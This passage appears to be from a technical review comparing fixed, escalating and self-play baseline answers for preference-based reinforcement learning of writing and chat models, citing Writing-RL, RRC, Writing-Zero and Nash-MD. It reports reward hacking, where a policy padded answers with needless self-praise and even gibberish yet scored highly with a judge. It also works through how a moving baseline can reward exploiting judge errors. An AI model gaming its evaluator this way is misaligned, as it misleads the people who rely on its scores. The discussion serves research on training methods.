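However, the version without access to the stored answer was also handicapped by its value function, which learned from a scalar model. The researchers had fitted that model so that the policy answer's score minus the stored answer's score matched the win probability. This fit is poor even in simple cases, because the scores of two equally good answers should differ by 0, but the win probability is 0.5. The value function also learned to predict only the policy answer's score, although the policy's reward depended on both answers. A fairer test would withhold the stored answer but train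 the value function on the actual rewards.

An uneven baseline should do less harm under GRPO, which has no value function and compares only answers scored against the same stored answer.

### Several stored answers per prompt

Using more than one stored answer also makes the baseline steadier. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) samples several answers to each prompt from a fixed model and gives the policy's answer 0.1 points for each one it beats. In the units of the best-of-n table, the average score of eight random samples has a spread of about 0.35 across prompts, which is less than the spread for a single best-of-50 answer. However, the eight samples are on average no better than one random sample.

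Comparing each policy answer with eight stored answers instead of one also helps when the judge returns only a winner. Each policy answer can then receive one of nine rewards instead of one of two, and because the stored answers vary in quality, a weak policy can usually beat a few of them. But with eight policy answers per prompt, the judge has to make 64 comparisons instead of eight.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that adding stored answers improved the trained policy, but by less and less. Eight or sixteen were enough for substantial gains, and with 256 the results levelled off or fell slightly. They suspect that so many samples from one model are too similar to add much information. We would also expect the gains to level off because each extra comparison adds less precision than the one before. For an answer that beats half of the fixed model's answers, the standard error of the estimated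 share is 18 percentage points with eight comparisons, 12.5 with sixteen and 3 with 256.

A policy rewarded for the number of wins against eight stored answers won 39.4% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. A policy rewarded with the probability of beating a single answer from the current policy won 35.8%. The source of the answers and the type of reward also differed, so the number of stored answers may explain only part of the difference.

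### Stored answers that get stronger

*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains models for long-form writing against a sequence of stored answers for each prompt. Each sequence has one answer each from the starting model, Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. A judge model grades all five, and the researchers order them by quality. Training begins with the lowest-graded answer. When the policy beats the current answer to a prompt, the next one in the sequence replaces it. After a tie or a loss, the answer stays the same. The reward is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

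Qwen-Plus also judges the comparisons, always with the policy's answer in second place. This order deliberately puts the policy at a disadvantage through position bias, and it needs half as many judgments as comparing each pair in both orders. If being shown first adds 0.8 to an answer's log-odds of winning, a policy answer as good as the stored one wins 31% of the time instead of 50%. This has the same effect as making the stored answer better by 0.8 log-odds units, provided Qwen-Plus does favour the first position.

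The rule for replacing answers is simple, but it can move the policy on to a stronger answer by luck, because a single win is enough and the sequence never moves back. If the policy has a 20% chance of beating the current answer, it has a 59% chance of winning at least once in four attempts. A run has about 400 steps with 32 answers each, so even with only 1,500 prompts the policy attempts each one fewer than nine times. Reaching the strongest of the five answers takes four wins, so on many prompts the policy probably never faces it.

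#### Fixed answers of different strength

To find out whether the sequence was necessary, Lei and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against fixed answers. They tested it on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks:

| Stored answers | WritingBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Starting model's own | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Highest-graded answer to each prompt | 82.51 |

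The score before training was 83.71, so training against the best available answers made the model worse. Lei and colleagues conclude that weak stored answers stop being useful once the policy wins easily, and that very strong ones make rewards too rare early in training. Their results support the second claim much better than the first. Training against the starting model's own answers gave a score only 0.18 points lower than training against Qwen-Plus's answers, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.23 across repeated evaluations of the model trained against Qwen-Plus.

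Qwen-Plus was only slightly stronger than the starting model, averaging 83.3 on three writing benchmarks compared with 82.2. The two fixed baselines that worked best were therefore both roughly level with the policy at the start. Since Qwen-Plus was also the judge, it may have favoured its own answers, which would have made them somewhat harder to beat.

The poor result with the highest-graded answers comes from an unusually hard test. Lei and colleagues chose training prompts on which the best available answer was furthest ahead of the starting model's, which made the highest-graded answers especially difficult to beat. The same selection helped when the stored answers came from Qwen-Plus, raising the score from 85.91 with the full set of prompts to 86.98.

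#### Why a much better answer teaches little

If the stored answer scores 4 units above the policy's and the judge returns only a winner, the policy wins 1.8% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. More than half of all batches of 32 answers then contain no win to learn from. If the policy improves by one unit, its win rate rises only to 4.7%.

Rare wins alone would leave the policy roughly where it started, but errors by the judge can make it worse. If the policy's answer is truly better in 1% of comparisons and the judge reverses 5% of its verdicts, about 84% of the recorded wins are mistakes. Training then mostly reinforces whatever caused the judge's errors. Lei and colleagues used a very low KL weight of 0.001, which would have done little to prevent this. Judge errors could therefore explain a score below the starting point, though they did not test this.

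The success of best-of-30 answers in the experiments of Xu, Zuo and colleagues is compatible with these results, because the best of 30 can be only modestly better than the starting model's average answer. A new sample from the starting model outscores the best of 30 only once in 31 attempts, but that frequency doesn't measure the size of the gap. If the starting model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 units, the best of 30 is about 1 unit above average, and an average answer still has a 27% chance of being preferred. Xu, Zuo and colleagues also use probabilities as rewards, so a narrow loss gets a higher reward than a heavy one. By contrast, answers from a much stronger model can be many standard deviations above the starting model's average.

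#### What the sequence adds

The same very strong answer can become a good baseline later. Once the policy has improved from 4 units behind to 1 unit behind, it wins 27% of the time, and further progress changes the reward substantially. This is the reason for bringing in stronger answers gradually. Lei and colleagues compared their sequence with two simpler arrangements and averaged the results over three writing benchmarks:

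| Training | Average score | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.17 | 0.10 |
| No schedule | 83.41 | 0.23 |
| Two fixed stages of difficulty | 83.83 | 0.54 |
| Stronger answer after each win | 84.49 | 0.37 |

Avoiding baseline answers that are far too strong made a much larger difference than changing the answers during training. More than half of the total gain came without any schedule. The sequence beat two fixed stages by 0.66 points, which is not much larger than the spread in either result. On WritingBench, the sequence scored 87.23, only 0.25 points above the best fixed baseline, although the two runs apparently used different sets of prompts.

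The strong models' answers helped as opponents but not as examples to imitate. Fine-tuning the same Qwen model on high-quality answers from this dataset lowered its average slightly, to 82.00. With a Llama model, fine-tuning moved the average from 84.04 to 84.07, while training against the sequence raised it to 87.29. The model-written answers cost about $609 in fees to generate, and developers can reuse them in later runs.

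### Choosing a middling answer on purpose

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a chatbot for emotional conversation. The researchers have Gemini 2.5 Pro write answers graded from 1 to 5, and deliberately store those graded 3 rather than the best ones. The policy earns a point on the empathy reward only by beating the stored answers. The researchers also discard prompts on which the policy already wins consistently. Using a single grade keeps the stored answers fairly even in quality, but it doesn't make them equally hard to beat, because the policy may be better at comforting someone than at celebrating with them.

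Their experiments on stored answers test whether to use one at all, not which grade works best. Using a scalar reward model called WorldPM, they compared rewarding the policy with the model's unmodified score and with its estimated probability that the policy's answer beats a stored one, this time highly graded. The policy began to inflate the length of its answers after about 3,000 training samples with the unmodified score, and after about 4,000 with the stored answer. The delay may have little to do with the stored answer's quality, since turning scores into probabilities also limits how much the policy can gain from a very high score.

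### Human exemplars as training opponents

A human exemplar could be too weak or too strong a baseline, depending on who wrote it. A capable policy would soon easily beat Reddit users' summaries, while a small model might almost never beat the work of experienced professionals. Exemplars by many writers would probably also vary more in quality than the best of 30 samples from one model.

No published experiment appears to have compared training a policy against human exemplars with training it against model samples, all else equal. *Writing-RL* compares only model-written answers, and Xu, Zuo and colleagues dismiss human-written ones because of their cost, without testing them.

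The closest case is *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), which uses expert demonstrations to train a policy to reason. A critic model judges the policy's answer against an expert's answer to the same question and either picks the better one or declares a tie. In an earlier version, the critic saw one answer at a time and had to tell whether it came from the expert or the policy. As the policy approached the expert's level, the critic could only guess, and training became unstable. Allowing ties was crucial to performance. Forcing a choice between two equally good answers makes the policy's reward random, so allowing ties should matter for any baseline that the policy comes to match.

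Another problem with human exemplars is that a judge may prefer model-written text. If the judge adds the same amount to the log-odds of every model answer, the exemplar acts as a weaker baseline, just as placing the policy's answer second makes the baseline act as a stronger one. The policy's better answers still score higher than its worse ones. But if the judge favors particular features, such as headings or length, the policy can increase its reward by exaggerating them. This can happen with any baseline, including a sample from the starting model.

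A fair experiment would have to separate the effect of who wrote the baseline from the effect of how strong it is. Researchers could choose expert-written exemplars and model samples that the starting model beats equally often, as judged by people, and train several policies against each. Without this matching, policies trained against the exemplars might do worse only because the exemplars were too hard to beat at the start.

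## Baselines that move with the policy

A policy can improve during training until a stored answer is too weak a baseline, and a developer who replaces stored answers has to keep finding better ones. Sampling the baseline answer from the current policy avoids both problems. The policy's average win rate then stays at 50%, so the baseline is never far too weak or far too strong. But developers then can't use that win rate to tell whether the policy is improving.

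### Why the signal doesn't saturate

A policy that wins 50% of comparisons with itself still gives some answers better than others. Suppose its answers to a prompt score 2.5 half the time and 3.5 the other half. Against a random answer from the same policy, the better answer wins 62% of the time and the worse one 38%. If training later raises both scores by 3, these win rates don't change. Against a stored answer that scores 0, the two answers' win rates differ by 4.7 percentage points before the increase and 0.3 points after it.

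A moving baseline also gives every prompt the same average reward, so PPO's value function doesn't have to learn how strong each prompt's stored answer is. The moving baseline also cancels out a judge's general preference for the model's style.

The signal can still fade if the policy gives nearly the same answer every time, because the two answers in each comparison are then about equally good and the verdicts are close to coin flips. Reinforcement learning often reduces the variety of a policy's answers. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, add a separate reward for answers that differ in meaning from others in the same group. They split each group into random pairs, judge every pair in both orders and drop the pairs with contradictory verdicts. On role-playing tasks, they report that their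 policies' answers formed about 30% more clusters of meaning than those of policies trained with GRPO. The extra reward probably explains this difference better than the pairing does.

### Writing-Zero's random baseline

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, use a moving baseline to teach creative writing, mostly in Chinese, to Qwen3-32B-Base, a pretrained model that nobody had fine-tuned on demonstrations. They trained a judge from the same model. It lists the criteria that matter for a pair of answers, writes a critique and gives each answer a score from 0 to 10. For each prompt, training then works as follows:

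1. The policy writes a group of answers, for example 16.
2. The algorithm picks one of them at random as the temporary baseline.
3. The judge compares every other answer with the baseline. An answer earns 1 if it gets the higher score and −1 if it ties or loses.
4. The algorithm skips the prompt if the rewards are too one-sided, which for 16 answers means that at least 13 have the same reward.
5. Otherwise, the update makes the answers that earned 1 more likely and the answers that earned −1 less likely. The next group supplies a new baseline.

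Comparing 16 answers against a single baseline from the group takes 15 comparisons, while comparing all pairs would take 120. But the baseline is picked at random, so it is sometimes one of the best or worst answers in its group, and the algorithm then skips the prompt. If the judge ranked all 16 answers consistently, the algorithm would skip about 40% of prompts. It would skip fewer if the verdicts were noisier.

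Jia and colleagues considered using one of the better answers from the previous round as the baseline. They rejected this because the policy improves so fast that such an answer soon becomes too weak, but they report no results for it.

They compared the trained policy with its starting model and with a policy trained by GRPO on a scalar reward model:

| Training | WritingBench | In-house writing test |
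|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Scalar reward with GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Writing-Zero | 8.29 | 3.84 |

The policy trained with the scalar reward scored higher on WritingBench, which Jia and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. They saw some of its answers turn into gibberish during training, yet it still scored highly. Its answers averaged 1,872 in length, including 417 of needless explanation, such as praise for how well the answer met the request. Writing-Zero's answers averaged 1,292, including 58 of explanation. The in-house test is only partly independent evidence, because its scores come from another reward model, which the researchers trained on human preferences between answers to the test's own 211 prompts. They report that these scores correlate strongly with human judgments.

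The two kinds of training gave closer results when they started from a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations. The scalar reward again led on WritingBench, by 8.77 to 8.68, and the moving baseline led on the in-house test, by 3.93 to 3.69. When people compared answers to 166 prompts, the policy trained with the moving baseline won 28 comparisons with the scalar-trained policy, tied 120 and lost 18. Its win rate, counting ties as half, was 53%, which could easily be chance. It improved much more clearly on its own starting model, with 47 wins, 106 ties and 13 losses.

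These results don't isolate the effect of the moving baseline, because the judge and the training algorithm also changed. GRPO already compares each answer with the rest of its group. If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the answers have similar scores, a random baseline from the group should favour much the same answers as a scalar reward does under GRPO. The judge may therefore explain more of the difference than the baseline. However, on existing pairs in a test of cultural and creative writing, the judge agreed with human preferences 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the scalar reward model.

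*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, comes closer to separating these effects. The judge writes criteria for each pair of answers, and the policy again learns from comparisons between each answer and a random one from the same group. The trained policy averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 69.4 when the judge applied the same general principles to one answer at a time and 68.4 with a scalar reward model. Comparing answers therefore seems to help beyond the choice of judge, but almost three quarters of the gain over the scalar reward came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2. Neither paper tests a fixed baseline, so stored answers might have produced as large an improvement.

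### When preferences run in a circle

Intransitive preferences are another reason to use a moving baseline. Suppose a model can write in three styles, R, S and T, and readers prefer R to S, S to T and T to R, each 70% of the time.

| Policy | Win rate against R | Win rate against S | Win rate against T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always R | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Always S | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Always T | 70% | 30% | 50% |
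| Each style a third of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the human exemplars are in style S, training against them produces a policy that writes in style R, which beats S 70% of the time but loses to T 70% of the time. Exemplars in another style would only change which style the policy loses to. A KL penalty reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If the starting model uses the three styles equally and β is 0.1, the best policy against S writes in R 87% of the time and beats T 35% of the time.

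The equal mixture has no such weakness, because it wins 50% against every style and therefore against any blend of them. Munos and colleagues define the general goal as

π* = the policy π with the highest value of min P(π ≻ π′),

where the minimum is over all possible opponents π′. They treat this as a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Because preferences are antisymmetric, the solution wins at least 50% of the time against any opponent.

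If preferences on a prompt fit the Bradley-Terry model, always giving the highest-scoring answer is a Nash solution. That answer also has the highest win rate against any fixed baseline, so without a KL penalty, training against a fixed baseline and training against a moving one have the same optimal policy. The case for a moving baseline based on circular preferences therefore depends on how common such preferences are. In the AlpacaEval experiment by Xu, Ruis and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's judgments on individual prompts were rarely circular.

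#### Disagreement between groups of people

Circular preferences may be more common when a preference model represents people with different tastes. Munos and colleagues describe three groups whose combined preferences among three answers form a circle. By their formula, if the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the Nash solution gives the answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. A scalar reward model fitted to the same preferences scores one answer slightly above the others, so a policy that maximises this score always gives that answer. If the first group grew from just under a third to just over a third, this policy would switch to another answer, while the Nash solution would hardly change.

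A mixture serves such a population better on average, but each person still sees only one answer, and some get one they like less than the alternatives. A policy conditioned on each user's group could do better than the mixture.

#### How self-play finds the mixture

*Self-play*, which trains a policy against its own answers, doesn't necessarily settle on the equal mixture. If the policy writes mostly in style R, style T wins most often and becomes more common. Once T dominates, S wins most often, and once S dominates, R does. The policy can keep cycling through the three styles, although its average over a long period may be close to the equal mixture.

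*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy can approach the Nash solution by training against itself. In an established method, two policies train against each other. If both start as the same policy and use the same learning rule, they face identical problems, because preferences are antisymmetric. They therefore make identical updates, so a developer needs only one of them. After T rounds, the average of all the policies so far is within 2 × regret / T of the Nash solution, where regret is how much better the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, would have done over those rounds. With a suitable learning rule, regret grows more slowly than T, so the error shrinks towards zero.

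Swamy and colleagues' algorithm, self-play preference optimisation, samples several attempts from the policy and has a preference model compare them in pairs. Each attempt's reward is the share of the others that it beats. They tested the algorithm on control tasks, not language. When a single underlying reward determined the preferences, it learned from fewer samples than methods that repeatedly fit a reward model. With noisy preferences, it did about as well as those methods. When preferences were cyclic (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), it consistently found the solution that mixes behaviours, while the reward-model method always settled on a single behaviour. These results support self-play over a learned scalar reward, but the experiments did not include a comparison with training against a fixed opponent.

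An average of past policies is awkward for large language models, because storing many copies takes a lot of memory. The method Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, avoids this by using a blend of the current policy and the starting model as the opponent. The blend multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer, after raising them to powers that set the balance between them. Munos and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, where the algorithm can adjust the probability of each answer separately, the latest policy itself approaches the Nash solution of a game with a KL penalty. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty gives this game exactly one equilibrium. The equilibrium satisfies the formula for the best policy against a fixed baseline, with the policy as its own baseline:

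π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) e^(P(y beats π | x)/β).

Fixed and moving baselines can be very similar in practice, differing only in where the answers come from. Munos and colleagues note that IPO optimises against a fixed opponent when its preference pairs come from an existing dataset, but approximates the Nash solution when the policy generates fresh pairs during training.

### No constant scale

A policy's win rate against itself can't show progress, and its win rate against the previous version can be misleading. In the example with three styles, a policy that moves from R to T, then to S and back to R beats its predecessor 70% of the time at every step, even though it ends with the style it started with.

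Even without circular preferences, the policy and its opponent can drift together towards whatever the judge overrates. Suppose that each added sentence of self-praise raises the judge's score by 0.5 and does nothing for readers. The first such sentence raises the win probability against an otherwise equal stored answer without self-praise by 12 points, from 50% to 62%. The sixth raises it by less than 3 points, because the answer already wins 92% of the time. But if the current policy already writes five such sentences in every answer, adding a sixth raises the win probability against that policy by 12 points. A moving baseline therefore keeps the signal strong both for genuine improvements and for changes that only exploit the judge's errors.

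Writing-Zero did not drift in this way. Its answers were only slightly longer than those of the researchers' fine-tuned model (1,292 against 1,251) and contained less needless explanation, possibly because the judge did not reward padding. A judge that favored length more strongly could produce the opposite result.

A KL penalty limits this drift. Blending the starting model into the opponent, as Nash-MD does, should also help, since the opponent then only partly follows the policy. Neither method shows whether the policy has improved. Measuring improvement requires a separate test on a constant scale, such as regular comparisons with the starting model or with another company's model. Jia and colleagues tracked Writing-Zero's progress with the reward model used in their in-house test, which was not part of the training reward.

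### Fixed and moving baselines in the same experiment

Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested both approaches in *RRC*. In one version, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and each answer earns 0.1 points for every one of the other seven it beats. In the other, each of the eight answers is compared with eight stored answers from a fixed model. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that reasons before answering, with reward models of two sizes.

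| Benchmark | 8B reward model: own group | 8B reward model: fixed answers | 3B reward model: own group | 3B reward model: fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| WildBench | 56.6 | 58.1 | 55.6 | 56.8 |
| MMLU-Redux | 55.1 | 55.4 | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 47.8 | 45.6 | 46.4 |

The fixed answers usually gave slightly higher scores. They led in 25 of 30 comparisons, counting the runs without reasoning and those with a Qwen policy, though on AlpacaEval 2 each version led in three of six. The individual differences are small enough to be chance. The two-point lead on Arena-Hard v2, for example, amounts to about ten of the 500 prompts the researchers used.

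Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the advantage to stability. They point out that with a moving baseline, an answer's reward can fall even though its quality hasn't changed, because its opponents have improved. This matters less under GRPO, which compares only rewards from the same step. They also argue that a moving baseline makes training noisier by adding a second term to the gradient, from the effect of each update on the opponent. But if the opponent is a sample from the policy, on average the two terms cancel exactly, since the policy's win rate against itself is 50% whatever its parameters. Self-play works because the algorithm treats the opponent's answers as fixed and leaves out the second term.

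The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using a fixed rather than a moving baseline. Comparing eight answers with each other takes 28 judgments per prompt, while comparing them with eight stored answers takes 64. The amount of information differs less than these totals suggest, because each answer's reward is based on seven comparisons in the first case and eight in the second. But a wrong verdict between two answers in the group raises one answer's reward and lowers the other's, which doubles the error in the gap between them. The gains from adding stored answers also levelled off, so the result for eight doesn't show that a larger stored set would increase the advantage.

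How the comparisons were turned into a reward mattered more than where the opponent came from. With the 8B reward model, replacing the probability of beating one answer from the current policy with a count of wins within the group raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.8 to 38.7, although the opponents still came from the current policy. Switching to fixed answers added only 0.7 points. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the larger gain, because with the 3B reward model and an equal number of judgments, counting wins within the group scored 36.4, compared with 32.8 for the probability-based reward.

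Stored answers also saved time, because the researchers could generate them before training. The whole process took 10.6 hours, compared with 13.2 hours for comparisons within the group. Avoiding stored answers is therefore a weaker reason to use moving baselines than it first appears.

The policies in this experiment probably did not improve enough for a fixed baseline to saturate. The Llama policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 27.4 before reinforcement learning to 39.4 with the stored answers. Under Bradley-Terry, and if all prompts are alike, the trained policy would beat its starting point only about 63% of the time. The logistic curve is nearly as steep there as at 50%, so if the fixed model was about as strong as the initial policy, its answers would have remained useful throughout.

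Writing-Zero improved much more, from 1.23 to 3.84 on its in-house test. If those scores behave like Bradley-Terry scores, the trained policy would beat its starting model about 93% of the time. Small differences between its answers would then change the reward against the starting model's stored answers only about a quarter as much as in an even contest. A moving baseline is most likely to help in long training runs like this one, but it also has more time to drift in them.
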